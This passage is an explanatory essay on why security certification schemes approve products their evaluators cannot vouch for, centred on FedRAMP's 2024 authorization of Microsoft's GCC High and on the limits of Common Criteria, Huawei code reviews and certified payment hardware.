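# Why security certification regimes approve systems their evaluators cannot vouch for

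## What a certificate claims, and who stands behind it

Security certification lets a buyer rely on someone else's examination of a product. A body independent of the maker checks the product, or documents about it, against written requirements and then formally states that the product meets them. The US government runs a large certification scheme for cloud computing services, and its system for allowing medical devices onto the market is similar. Similar schemes are now developing for AI models.

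Such schemes sometimes approve products that their own reviewers could not assess. In late 2024, reviewers at the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for federal agencies, reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture" after examining GCC High, a Microsoft cloud suite for sensitive government data. FedRAMP authorized the suite on December 26, according to the news organization ProPublica, which reviewed internal FedRAMP documents.

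Some of the explanation lies in the word "approved". People use it for several different statements, and different people make them.

### Who does what

The producer builds the product and usually knows more about it than anyone else will. It decides how much of that knowledge to share, and it loses sales if the product is refused a certificate. The assessor examines the product and reports what it found. Under FedRAMP, most assessors are private firms, and the cloud company hires and pays the one that examines it. An assessor knows what the producer has shown it and what its own tests found. It may lose the client if it is too strict, or its accreditation if it is too lax. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes accreditation as an outside body's formal statement that an assessing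 organization is competent to do its job.

The certifier, which for cloud services is FedRAMP, reads the assessor's findings and decides whether to grant approval. It has usually seen less of the product than the assessor has, though it can ask for more. It can be criticized both for delaying approval and for approving a service that is later breached. ProPublica describes companies and agencies impatient with FedRAMP's slow reviews. It also quotes Brian Conrad, a former interim director of FedRAMP, on a 2023 call with the White House. He concluded from the call that the programme would be blamed politically if hackers broke into any service it had authorized.

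The authorizing official is a senior person at the agency that wants to use the product. NIST's *authorizing official* definition describes someone with the authority to "formally assume responsibility" for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. The official signs the decision to use the system and is answerable for that decision if the system fails badly. The official knows the agency's needs and data far better than the certifier does, but knows the product mainly through its file.

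A relying party, finally, is anyone who uses the product because it is approved, without examining it. Agencies can easily become relying parties. The government set up FedRAMP so that they could skip repeat reviews, and ProPublica found that they often lack the staff for thorough ones, so the authorizing official who signs for an agency may in practice be a relying party too. People whose court records are stored on the system have no part in this process, though a breach would also harm them.

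People who design certification schemes know that letting one organization hold several of these roles can compromise an evaluation. Common Criteria (2022), the evaluation manual for an international standard on the security of IT products, requires different organizations to act as developer, evaluator and "evaluation authority" (the certifier) "to prevent undue influence". The developer may still also be the sponsor, the party that commissions the evaluation.

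### What each approval asserts

Attestation is the general term for issuing a statement "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". *Attestation*, a glossary entry from the European cloud project Gaia-X, reproduces this definition from the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000. According to a note to the definition, this assurance does not by itself carry a contractual or legal guarantee. A producer can attest to its own product, which Carnahan and Phelps call a supplier's declaration. They think it suits cases where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with a harmful one.

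A certification is an attestation from a third party, independent of both maker and user. Its worth depends on the "specified requirements". In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers the safety of a coffee pot's cord but ignores its heating element will not give a buyer confidence in the pot. A certificate of conformity to that standard could still be accurate.

The requirement can also be largely procedural. The statute reproduced on FedRAMP's website defines a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a cloud product has "completed a FedRAMP authorization process" or has received a provisional authorization from the programme's board. Under the U.S. Code, the independent assessors whom the programme may use attest to the "quality and compliance of security assessment materials" that the cloud company provides. Read literally, a FedRAMP certificate is a statement about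 a process and a set of documents. The process ought to establish whether the product is secure, but the certificate can be true even if nobody has done so.

An authorization to operate is more a decision than a finding. An older NIST definition describes it as a senior official's decision to let a system run and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the agency's operations, its assets and individuals. Each agency makes its own. Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) drafted for its customers, an agency must complete its own authorization before it uses a cloud service inside a federal system, whatever certificate the service already holds. For years FedRAMP also called its own approval an "authorization", and it concedes in *What's Changing in 2026* that "far too many people both inside and outside government" took this for a blanket acceptance of risk across all agencies. It now calls the approval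 a FedRAMP Certification.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally lets manufacturers sell moderate-risk medical devices, such as dialysis equipment and many catheters, through a process called clearance, in which they show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The FDA reserves the word "approval" for a more demanding route, in which the maker of a device such as a mechanical heart valve must produce valid scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance the device is safe and effective. Under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a company that implies otherwise is guilty of misbranding.

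None of these approvals is a statement that the product is secure, though buyers tend to read them that way. Officials disagree about how far FedRAMP's job extends. A 2024 White House memorandum called for "an expert program that can analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud providers, and the definitions that FedRAMP (2026) published in June make the programme the "final assessor" for its certification. Yet the General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. On that view, the assessor vouches for the documents, the certifier vouches for the process, and the official relies on both when signing.

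### Three verdicts and two answers

An honest examination can end in one of three verdicts: the evidence shows that the product meets the requirements, shows that it fails them, or shows neither. The third verdict, undetermined, describes only the evidence, so the product may still be excellent.

In a Common Criteria evaluation, every verdict is "inconclusive" until the evaluator assigns a pass or a fail, and the product passes overall only if it passes on every part. The evaluator must fully understand the evidence before giving a pass, and must fail incoherent evidence. But buyers want to know whether they may buy the product, and most regimes give them a yes or a no. Undetermined cases therefore have to be approved or rejected, either by a rule or, if there is none, by habit.

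Several written rules require a negative result when an evaluator cannot reach a conclusion. The ND iTC, a technical group that writes Common Criteria test procedures for network devices, makes the overall verdict a fail if there is any required activity the evaluator cannot successfully complete. Rare exceptions need the certifier's agreement and must be documented in the evaluation report. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a NIST guide to checking how organizations outside government protect sensitive federal information, gives assessors two possible findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second also covers cases where the assessor could not get enough information to decide. This is cautious, but someone who reads only the finding cannot tell a known defect from a missing document.

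Rules like that of Ross and Pillitteri govern what the assessor writes down. What the certifier or the authorizing official then does with an "other than satisfied" finding depends on the burden of proof, meaning who loses when nobody can show anything. Under the FDA's own account of its powers, equally thin evidence would lead to different outcomes for different products. A drug company must demonstrate that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so a drug with inadequate evidence stays off the market. The maker of a new infant formula must notify the agency at least 90 days before selling it, and can go ahead if the agency does not object. Makers can sell many dietary supplements without notifying the agency at all.

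With the same evaluation work, a certifier's approvals can differ greatly depending on how it treats products whose soundness is undetermined. Suppose that 80 of 100 products are sound and 20 are not, and that evaluators reach a correct verdict on half of each group and no verdict on the rest. A certifier that rejects the undetermined products approves 40, all of them sound, and turns away another 40 sound ones for lack of evidence. A certifier that accepts them approves 90, of which 10 are unsound.

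The choice also changes what producers do. If a regime refuses undetermined cases, the maker of a sound product has every reason to supply the missing evidence, so fewer sound products should be turned away. If it approves them, the maker of an unsound product does best to withhold the evidence that would make it fail. A critic of strict rules could reply that refusal keeps useful products from people who need them, which matters a great deal when good evidence is expensive or the system already in use is worse.

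A certifier can also put off deciding, which is often not neutral. FedRAMP let agencies deploy GCC High while its review was still running, and under that kind of arrangement a pending review has the same effect as approval until it ends. The programme's 2026 definitions do contain a strict default, but it applies to rating a problem's effect, not to deciding whether to certify. If nobody knows how badly a problem would affect customers, the provider should treat the effect as debilitating until someone proves otherwise.

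### Rubber-stamping

Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that the programme is now little more than a rubber stamp for industry. The term is more useful if it means that a certifier approves products at nearly the same rate whether or not they meet the requirements. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which is that somebody approves too much.

In the earlier market of 80 sound and 20 unsound products, a discriminating certifier approves 95% of the sound products and 20% of the unsound ones, while a rubber-stamping certifier approves 95% of both.

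| | Discriminating certifier | Rubber-stamping certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sound products approved | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Unsound products approved | 4 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| All approvals | 80 | 95 |
| Share of approved products that are sound | 95% | 80% |
| Share of refused products that are unsound | 80% | 20% |

But 80% of the market was sound before anyone examined it. A buyer learns nothing from a rubber-stamped certificate, because choosing from that certifier's list is no better than choosing at random from the whole market. Refusals are uninformative too, since the refused products are no worse on average than the rest.

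In general, the odds that an approved product is sound equal the odds before approval multiplied by the ratio of the approval rate for sound products to the rate for unsound ones. Here the odds start at 4 to 1. The discriminating certifier's ratio is 95 to 20, or 4.75, which raises the odds to 19 to 1. The rubber-stamping certifier's ratio is 1, so the odds remain 4 to 1.

A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If 99 products in 100 were sound, the discriminating certifier would approve about 94 of the 100, almost as many as the rubber-stamping one approves in the table. To support the charge, a critic has to know how the certifier treats unsound products, which requires an independent way to identify them.

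A certifier can become a rubber stamp even if no one is lazy and its evaluators write truthful reports. Suppose 100 products become so hard to inspect that evaluators reach no verdict on any of them. If the certifier treats "undetermined" as a yes, it will approve all 100.

Honest error is a different problem. The discriminating certifier approved four unsound products because its examination missed their flaws, but its approvals still carry information. In a fraud, someone corrupts the evidence before the certifier sees it, so the certifier might judge every file on its merits and still go wrong. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture, alleging that she hid a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and told others to conceal the "true state of the system" during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty.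 Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government itself.

Reasoned acceptance of a known risk is harder to tell apart from rubber-stamping. An authorizing official may sign for a system with a well-documented flaw because the work cannot wait and the flaw looks tolerable. FedRAMP's "accepted vulnerability" category includes weaknesses a provider does not intend to fix fully. When FedRAMP explained why it dropped its old "plans of action and milestones", nominally repair schedules, it said that providers mostly used them to accept weaknesses for long periods. Accepting a risk is not improper, but the official has to know roughly what could go wrong, and how badly, to weigh it against the benefit. An official who signs for an undetermined product has no such estimate, though the signature looks the same. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what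 finding would have led to a refusal, because someone who weighed a known risk can usually name one.

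## The approval of Microsoft's GCC High by FedRAMP

The first FedRAMP reviewers to examine GCC High would not approve it without a diagram from Microsoft showing how one service, the email platform, encrypted data in transit. One reviewer later called the request "our litmus test". Microsoft never sent a diagram that satisfied them. FedRAMP stopped the review in 2023, restarted it in 2024, and approved the whole suite that December, although the encryption question was still unresolved.

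Almost everything known about what happened inside this review comes from ProPublica, which obtained internal memos, logs, emails and meeting minutes and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. Several spoke anonymously, and much of the testimony comes from FedRAMP's side of the dispute. Microsoft and one of its assessors gave their own accounts. The Justice Department and the General Services Administration (GSA), FedRAMP's parent agency, mostly declined to discuss the case.

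### How FedRAMP worked from 2011 to 2024

Before 2011, each federal agency that wanted a cloud service vetted it separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security requirements differently. In 2011 the Obama administration adopted the Cloud First policy, which required agencies to use cloud tools wherever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. The memorandum that founded FedRAMP, *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011), directed agencies to use the programme whenever they authorized a cloud service. At FedRAMP's launch, the internet industry news site CircleID (2011) listed "do once, use many times" among the programme's benefits.

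Agencies would reuse a package of documents: the provider's security plan, an assessor's report, a schedule for fixing known problems, and a plan for monitoring the service afterwards. FedRAMP kept the packages in a central repository. To get its package approved, a provider could either apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA, or find an agency willing to authorize the service first. FedRAMP's small staff could not keep up with demand, according to ProPublica, and the backlog pushed many agencies towards the second route.

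FedRAMP's web page *Agency Authorization*, as it stood in December 2020, describes that route. The provider writes a security plan, and its partner agency approves it. An assessor tests the system while the developers leave it unchanged. The assessor then reports its findings and recommends whether to authorize the system, and the provider draws up a plan to address the findings. The agency reviews all of this, asks for more testing if it wants to, and signs an authorization letter if it accepts the risk. After the agency signs, the package goes to FedRAMP's office, which reviews it and decides whether to grant a FedRAMP authorization.

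FedRAMP's staff therefore reviewed a product last, and refusing it meant contradicting an agency that had already approved it and might already be using it.

Providers also benefited before FedRAMP made a final decision, because its public website, the Marketplace, listed services still under review as "in process". FedRAMP's *Agency Playbook* defines this label as covering providers "actively working toward a FedRAMP Authorization". When FedRAMP introduced the label, its officials told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that agencies would be able to see what they could buy from companies still seeking approval. The listing was close to free advertising on a site that buyers associated with government approval.

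Around 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had still authorized many packages with missing details. A former reviewer told ProPublica that FedRAMP responded by starting to examine new packages more closely. GCC High came up for review just as FedRAMP was becoming stricter.

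### The Justice Department signs first

Some Justice Department officials were nervous about moving court and law enforcement records to the cloud because they did not know who might gain access. The department's rules allowed only US citizens to help develop, operate or maintain its computer systems, unless it granted a waiver. An official involved in the decision told ProPublica that the department's specialists recommended GCC High because they believed it could meet these needs.

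An outside assessor evaluated the suite, and the department then evaluated the suite itself and found it acceptable. Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, made the decision official in early 2020 and soon deployed GCC High across the department. Her decision also put the suite on the Marketplace as "in process". Microsoft dates the agency authorization to April 2020, the same month the package reached FedRAMP.

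### The missing diagrams

"GCC High" is an umbrella name for many services within Office 365, and FedRAMP had to review all of them. Its reviewers soon noticed that the package lacked data flow diagrams, which trace the route data takes from server to server and mark where the system encrypts and decrypts it. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit so that a hacker who intercepts the data cannot read it. A general statement that a service uses encryption is not enough, because data may still be readable on part of the route.

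The reviewers asked for a diagram of each service. Microsoft said this was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email platform, and moving on to the others once they had the right level of detail. Months later Microsoft sent a white paper that described its encryption strategy but left out where along the route data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP supplied a template showing the detail it wanted, but the diagrams Microsoft sent back still fell short. A former reviewer told ProPublica that the team never got past Exchange.

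Microsoft blames the request. John Bergin, who became its main contact with the government on the matter, called it a "rock fetching exercise", a chore in which whatever you bring back is the wrong rock. He admitted that the company was "maybe incompetent in how we drew drawings", but said that FedRAMP had no standard for drawing them. A company spokesperson said that providers had to guess how much detail to include, that Microsoft "found alternate ways to share that information", and that it supplied "comprehensive documentation" throughout.

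The complaint about standards is partly justified, since an applicant cannot reliably meet an unwritten requirement. But FedRAMP sent a template, and its reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. If the reviewers are right, the lack of a standard cannot be the whole explanation.

The rest of the explanation may lie in the product. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist who worked with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, told ProPublica that Amazon and Google had built their clouds from the ground up. Microsoft had built on decades-old software, and two people involved in building cloud services for federal customers said that its own engineers had struggled for years to map how its products fitted together. One FedRAMP reviewer compared the result to a "pile of spaghetti pies". Microsoft rejects the description and says that it runs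 one of the broadest platforms in the world, that its cloud products meet federal requirements, and that the work of "disentangling, isolating, and hardening systems is continuous".

On this account, Microsoft may have been unable to explain the system, rather than unwilling. If so, it wasn't stonewalling, but buyers would have little reason to feel reassured.

### What the assessors said in private

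Microsoft hired two assessors in turn, first Coalfire and then Kratos. FedRAMP knew that a firm might hesitate to criticize the client paying it, so it encouraged assessors to tell it confidentially about any concern they would not raise with the client or put in an official report. In ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026), a former FedRAMP reviewer says that both firms did so in 2020 and "readily admitted" that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. The reviewer says both firms recommended the product anyway.

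Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would ever sign off on a product it could not fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP's rules required, and it does not regard its conversations with FedRAMP as back-channelling. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Microsoft says it knew of no private channel and would not have needed one because it was open with auditors.

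The claim about what the two firms said therefore rests on one unnamed witness. There is better evidence that FedRAMP was unhappy with Kratos. It placed the firm on a "corrective action plan", which can end in the loss of accreditation, because it thought Kratos should have pushed Microsoft harder. Kratos confirms that FedRAMP took this action, which it disagreed with, but it gave some of its assessors extra training.

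People who worked with FedRAMP told ProPublica that the private channel revealed security problems the government might otherwise never have heard about, but admitted that it undermined the idea of an independent assessor. If an assessor shares a doubt only in private, the official report stays the same, and an agency reading the file would see the recommendation without the doubt. GSA did not answer questions about the channel, but said the "correct process" is for an assessor to record a problem as a formal finding so that the provider has a chance to fix it.

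### FedRAMP ends the review

In the summer of 2023, FedRAMP learned through the White House that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorized. The hackers had stolen emails from the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and others. GCC is a separate product from GCC High, and ProPublica does not attribute any breach of GCC High to the gaps FedRAMP's reviewers complained about.

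Chris DeRusha, the White House's chief information security officer, called Brian Conrad, then FedRAMP's interim director. Conrad expected political blame for any future hack. He understood from the call that he had to hold every provider, including Microsoft, to the same standard, and that the White House would back him if he stood firm. DeRusha has confirmed Conrad's account of the call.

That October, Conrad wrote to Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending the engagement. After three years, he said, "we still lack visibility into the security gaps". His staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 "technical deep dive" sessions with the company, but still did not have the data flow diagrams. If Microsoft wanted an authorization, it would have to start again. 480 hours is about twelve weeks of work for one full-time reviewer, which is not much for a suite of this size, but most of what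 the reviewers lacked was information that only Microsoft could supply.

A reviewer explaining the decision to Justice Department officials said the team was asking no more of Microsoft than of any other provider, according to minutes of the meeting. The reviewer said the team had particular reason to insist because it had found a problem whenever it managed to see inside one of the product's "black boxes", and added, "We can't even quantify the unknowns."

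If that description is accurate, the reviewers had some evidence about the parts they could not inspect. Finding a problem in each of the first few parts of a system is a reason to expect more in the rest, just as finding none is a modest reason for optimism. This evidence did not settle whether the whole system was secure, but it meant that a neutral assumption about the uninspected parts would have been too favorable.

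### The argument of December 2023

Starting over would signal to the market that something was wrong with GCC High, and Microsoft was furious. Bergin, a former Army official, looked for support inside the government. A Justice Department official told ProPublica that he urged the department to "throw around our weight" with FedRAMP.

The parties met in December at GSA's headquarters in Washington. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and across from Conrad. Bergin interrupted a FedRAMP reviewer's presentation to point out that the department and the outside assessor had already reviewed the product. FedRAMP, he said, "should essentially just accept" their findings. Rogers supported him and criticized FedRAMP's work, two people at the meeting said.

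Bergin does not dispute this account. He told ProPublica that evaluating cloud products was the assessors' job and that FedRAMP approved the assessors. If FedRAMP would not accept their answers, he said, it should have taken that up with Kratos, and "that's not a 'me' problem." He had found a real inconsistency, since FedRAMP distrusted an assessor's work but still let it assess. That did not oblige FedRAMP to accept the findings, however. Under its published procedure, FedRAMP reviewed each package after the agency had signed and then made its own decision, which would be pointless if the earlier reviews bound it.

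The White House later sided with FedRAMP on this question. Its July 2024 memorandum, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), called for the programme to "consistently assess and validate" providers' "complex architectures and encryption schemes". It also left it to FedRAMP's director, not the agencies, to decide what risk was acceptable for a FedRAMP authorization.

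Rogers now works for Microsoft and declined an interview. Through the company, she calls FedRAMP's approach "misguided" and says it wrongly dismissed her department's thorough work on the product. Eric Mill, then GSA's executive director for cloud strategy, told ProPublica that FedRAMP's staff and contractors thought she "simply was not willing to put heat to Microsoft".

She also had a stake in the result. Without FedRAMP's approval, she would be the official answerable if hackers broke into a system she had authorized. Her department could not easily stop using GCC High, and it considered the cloud an improvement on the old government data centres. A security gap in GCC High is a reason to leave it only if the alternative is safer, and ProPublica does not report that anyone compared the two.

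### A second review and an approval

GCC High continued to spread while its FedRAMP status was in doubt. In an April 2024 post, Microsoft listed the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Treasury alongside Justice as agencies that had authorized it. The post also advertised FedRAMP High "equivalency", which amounts to claiming to meet the programme's strictest standard before receiving its approval.

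Defense contractors such as Boeing also bought the suite, because the Pentagon required their cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards. To reassure them, Microsoft cited a validation by Kratos, the firm whose work had dissatisfied FedRAMP. The Pentagon also set out what evidence contractors needed for a service without FedRAMP authorization, and *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (Salmon, 2024) explained to Microsoft's customers how to request it. Some contractors still worried that they were breaking the rules, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the stalemate. Former GSA and FedRAMP employees said Rogers kept pressing the office to "get this thing over the line".

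FedRAMP also faced criticism for being slow in general. In a September 2024 letter (House Oversight Committee, 2024), subcommittee chair Nancy Mace complained that FedRAMP had closed the Joint Authorization Board route without a replacement, leaving companies in limbo. The letter does not mention GCC High, but it shows that at least some of the pressure from Congress was for faster approvals.

FedRAMP had hired a new permanent director, Pete Waterman, that summer. Within about a month he restarted the review with a new team, which set aside the dispute over diagrams and tried to examine evidence from Microsoft. The team's leader soon complained about "getting stiff-armed" by the company. The team got through only two of the many services in GCC High, Exchange Online and the meeting and messaging service Teams.

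In the two parts of the system it examined, the team found "issues that are fundamental" to managing risk, including how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, according to a summary of the findings that ProPublica reviewed. The team also said that poor security documentation would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions". It reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing the system's overall security, so it could not reach a verdict on the rest.

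This second review weakens Microsoft's explanation of the first. If the problem had been a disagreement over how to draw diagrams, a new team that did not insist on diagrams should have got further. Both teams worked for the same office, so they were not fully independent, but they took different approaches and reached similar conclusions. Microsoft says that FedRAMP never sent it this feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said that such language would normally accompany a finding of "not worthy".

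FedRAMP approved the suite anyway. The summary explained that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." The team judged it a "better value" to authorize the product on condition that government oversight continued. ProPublica adds that FedRAMP also lacked the resources to continue the review. Neither reason concerns whether the product was secure, and FedRAMP had increased the disruption a refusal would cause by allowing agencies to deploy the product while it deliberated.

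Conditions of this kind were not unusual at FedRAMP, but it was unusual to attach them to a product its reviewers knew so little about. The December 26 authorization came with a cover report that listed the deficiencies and noted that the product carried unknown risks, according to people familiar with the report. In it, FedRAMP advised agencies to review the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft. The warning was honest, but it referred agencies to the company that had failed to satisfy FedRAMP's own reviewers for almost five years.

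Microsoft says it has met the conditions of the agreement. In the post *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026), the Microsoft vice president responsible for Office 365 engineering, describes GCC High as "fully authorized" after a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, assessors and FedRAMP. He says the authorization shows that the product satisfies the applicable requirements, with "residual items" left to the usual repair plans. He calls recent reporting "flawed" but does not identify an error in it or address the "lack of confidence" finding. His description may fit all the reviewers' work since 2020, but it is hard to reconcile with a final review that covered two services.

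GSA did not respond to written questions about GCC High. It told ProPublica in general terms that FedRAMP has made "significant reforms to strengthen governance" since the product arrived in 2020.

### Engineers in China

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that for about a decade Microsoft had used foreign engineers, some in China, to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. US staff called "digital escorts" supervised them, often without the expertise to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft had a similar arrangement for GCC. A Justice Department employee told ProPublica that officials there learned from its reporting, not from Microsoft or FedRAMP, that Microsoft had also used China-based engineers on GCC High.

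This mattered to the Justice Department because its rule on US citizens was one of the security needs that GCC High was meant to meet. Microsoft acknowledges that the written security plan it gave the department for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. The company told ProPublica that it had described the escort arrangement for GCC in its FedRAMP documents, but would not say whether those documents mentioned China.

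The Defense Department reacted most sharply. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" to Microsoft over a "breach of trust", and the department began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. Such a letter is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to a contract being terminated (Dudley, 2025, *Pentagon Warns Microsoft*). Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

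The security plan on which the reviews depended left out a fact of obvious importance to the first agency to approve the product, although none of this proves that an engineer in China misused GCC High. Better encryption diagrams would probably not have revealed that fact, because they show how data moves, not who maintains the servers. The reviewers' worry about unknown risks was reasonable, but they had looked mainly at encryption.

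### Officials who moved to Microsoft

Microsoft later hired two senior Justice Department officials. Rogers joined in 2025. Lisa Monaco, who left office as deputy attorney general in January 2025, became the company's president of global affairs. In 2021 Monaco had launched an initiative to pursue contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity, using the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

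Microsoft says there was "absolutely no connection" between Rogers's hiring and the decisions about GCC High, that both hirings complied with "all rules, regulations, and ethical standards", and that Monaco does not work on federal contracts. ProPublica reports no evidence that either woman had a job there in mind when she made decisions about the company, and the order of events alone cannot show it. The department that first vouched for GCC High would also prosecute a provider for lying about its security. There is no public sign that it has brought such a case against Microsoft or anyone else involved in the authorization.

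Nor does any inquiry into the approval itself, whether by Congress, an inspector general or FedRAMP, appear to have become public.

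## Opacity: why evaluators cannot see inside a product

FedRAMP's reviewers never got a clear account of how GCC High encrypted email in transit, and it is still uncertain whether Microsoft withheld the information or did not have it. Withheld information and missing records are two common reasons an evaluator cannot see inside a product. The product may also be too large to examine in the time allowed, or nobody may have a method for examining it. Several of these reasons can apply at once, but each needs a different remedy.

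### Four sources of opacity

A producer may withhold information the evaluator needs, perhaps to protect a trade secret or hide a defect. In either case, the certifier can make disclosure a condition of approval and offer a secure place to read confidential material.

Pressure works less well on a producer that has no adequate record of its own system. The Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei is a well-documented example. From 2010, evaluators with British security clearances examined its equipment at a Huawei-owned centre in Banbury. They could read the source code, which engineers write, but networks run a translated version called the binary. The evaluators could not confirm that the binaries in British networks came from the code they had read. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* attributes this to Huawei's disorderly process for building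 software. One version of its base station software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. The board had "limited confidence" in Huawei's ability to understand what went into any given build.

When records are missing, the producer has to fix the problem through engineering work, which can take years. Better documents from Huawei would not have been enough. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose chief executive chaired the HCSEC Oversight Board, concluded that the build process needed re-engineering from scratch, and Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. Two years later, the board reported progress in matching source code to binaries, but no overall improvement towards the quality that NCSC expected (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2021).

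A product's size makes it hard to evaluate even when the producer is open and well organized. Suppose a product has 40 on/off settings. An evaluator can try each setting alone in 40 tests, but there are 780 pairs of settings and more than a trillion combinations overall. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former laboratory evaluator's survey of how product evaluations fail, describes test procedures that cover each option alone but do not require testing combinations.

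More time and staff make a large product easier to evaluate, and so does simplifying the product. Huawei's next version of the base station software had 6 full copies of OpenSSL instead of 70. An evaluator can also examine a random sample of the parts, which gives a fair picture of common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If one part in a hundred has a serious flaw, a sample of 20 will contain no flawed part about 82% of the time.

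Sometimes evaluators have no method for reading the product, even with full access and unlimited time. Large AI models are the most prominent example. Patel points out that conventional tests work through a list of claimed behaviours, but a machine-learning component follows a learned function that nobody can write out as a list. Until someone invents a method, a certifier can limit its certificate to what tests of the product's behaviour can establish, or limit where buyers may use the product.

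### Telling withheld information from missing records

Evaluators have difficulty telling whether a producer is unwilling or unable to answer, because in both cases the replies are late and incomplete. A company that no longer understands its own system may prefer to claim confidentiality, and one with something to hide may say that the request is too difficult.

Both problems can contribute to a single gap in documentation. Encryption depends on random numbers, which a device usually gets from a physical source inside a chip. Laboratories ask where that randomness comes from, but the chip often comes from another company. Patel describes such a source as one that the vendor "cannot document and the silicon supplier will not".

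When NCSC visited Huawei in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its intended process for managing software components, with some evidence that its engineers followed it. NCSC then checked for itself by choosing a component, OpenSSL, and having specific queries run on Huawei's live development database. The results showed that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of versions, some with known vulnerabilities. An evaluator who watches a producer look something up can see whether the record exists, which is hard to learn from a document prepared for the occasion. The producer can refuse such a visit, but it would then clearly be withholding something.

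### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Under Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating IT products, an evaluator may see a good deal and still leave out what matters most to a buyer. The vendor starts by writing a security target, which defines the part of the product to be evaluated, its security functions and the vendor's assumptions about its surroundings. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the vendor submits the target and supporting evidence to a private testing laboratory. The laboratory checks the evidence against the target, runs its own tests and analyses the product for vulnerabilities. A government body licenses the laboratories, reviews their reports and issues the certificates, which more than thirty countries recognize.

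Evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, grade how rigorous this checking is. A higher level requires more evidence and deeper scrutiny, but it does not broaden the vendor's claim. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of narrow claims. One version of Windows earned EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. A network camera earned its certificate on the assumption that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera against such a device.

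A vendor can also narrow the claim by leaving a function to systems outside the product. If the security target leaves logins to the customer's directory system, the laboratory assumes logins are secure and does not test them. Patel thinks that each such step may be reasonable but that enough of them "hollow the evaluation out".

The United States has dropped assurance levels and now requires every product in a category to meet the same published profile exactly. This makes certificates easier to compare and gives vendors less room to choose a convenient claim. But the laboratory's search for vulnerabilities is modest. It looks up publicly known flaws and tests whether they apply to the product, assuming an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment. The full technical report goes to the certifier but not to buyers.

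### A payment terminal and a bank's key store

Common Criteria's requirements for PIN entry devices, the keypads on which shoppers type their PINs, sensibly included that they resist the addition of a device to record the PIN. The Ingenico i3300, a card-payment terminal, was advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) report in *How Certification Systems Fail* that a criminal could defeat it by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a line that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. The terminal had a rear compartment with room for the recording device. Criminals were already making similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

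Murdoch and colleagues asked who had approved the terminal, but they could not learn the laboratory's name and were refused its report, though both should have been public. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government certifier had reviewed the work. APACS, the British banking body that ran the arrangement, called such terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified". The researchers wrote that GCHQ, the agency responsible for Common Criteria in Britain, "appears uninterested" in protecting the Common Criteria name. The two terms are easy to confuse, and Patel, writing fourteen years later, calls the same terminal certified.

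This secrecy also hurt bank customers, who had not chosen the terminal. When they disputed fraudulent payments, banks cited the certification but often did not disclose the reports, so the customers' experts could not look for gaps in the evaluation.

Murdoch and colleagues describe a different failure in the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant module in which banks kept their encryption keys. It had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. The evaluation covered the hardware and core software, but not the additional program that decided who could extract a key.

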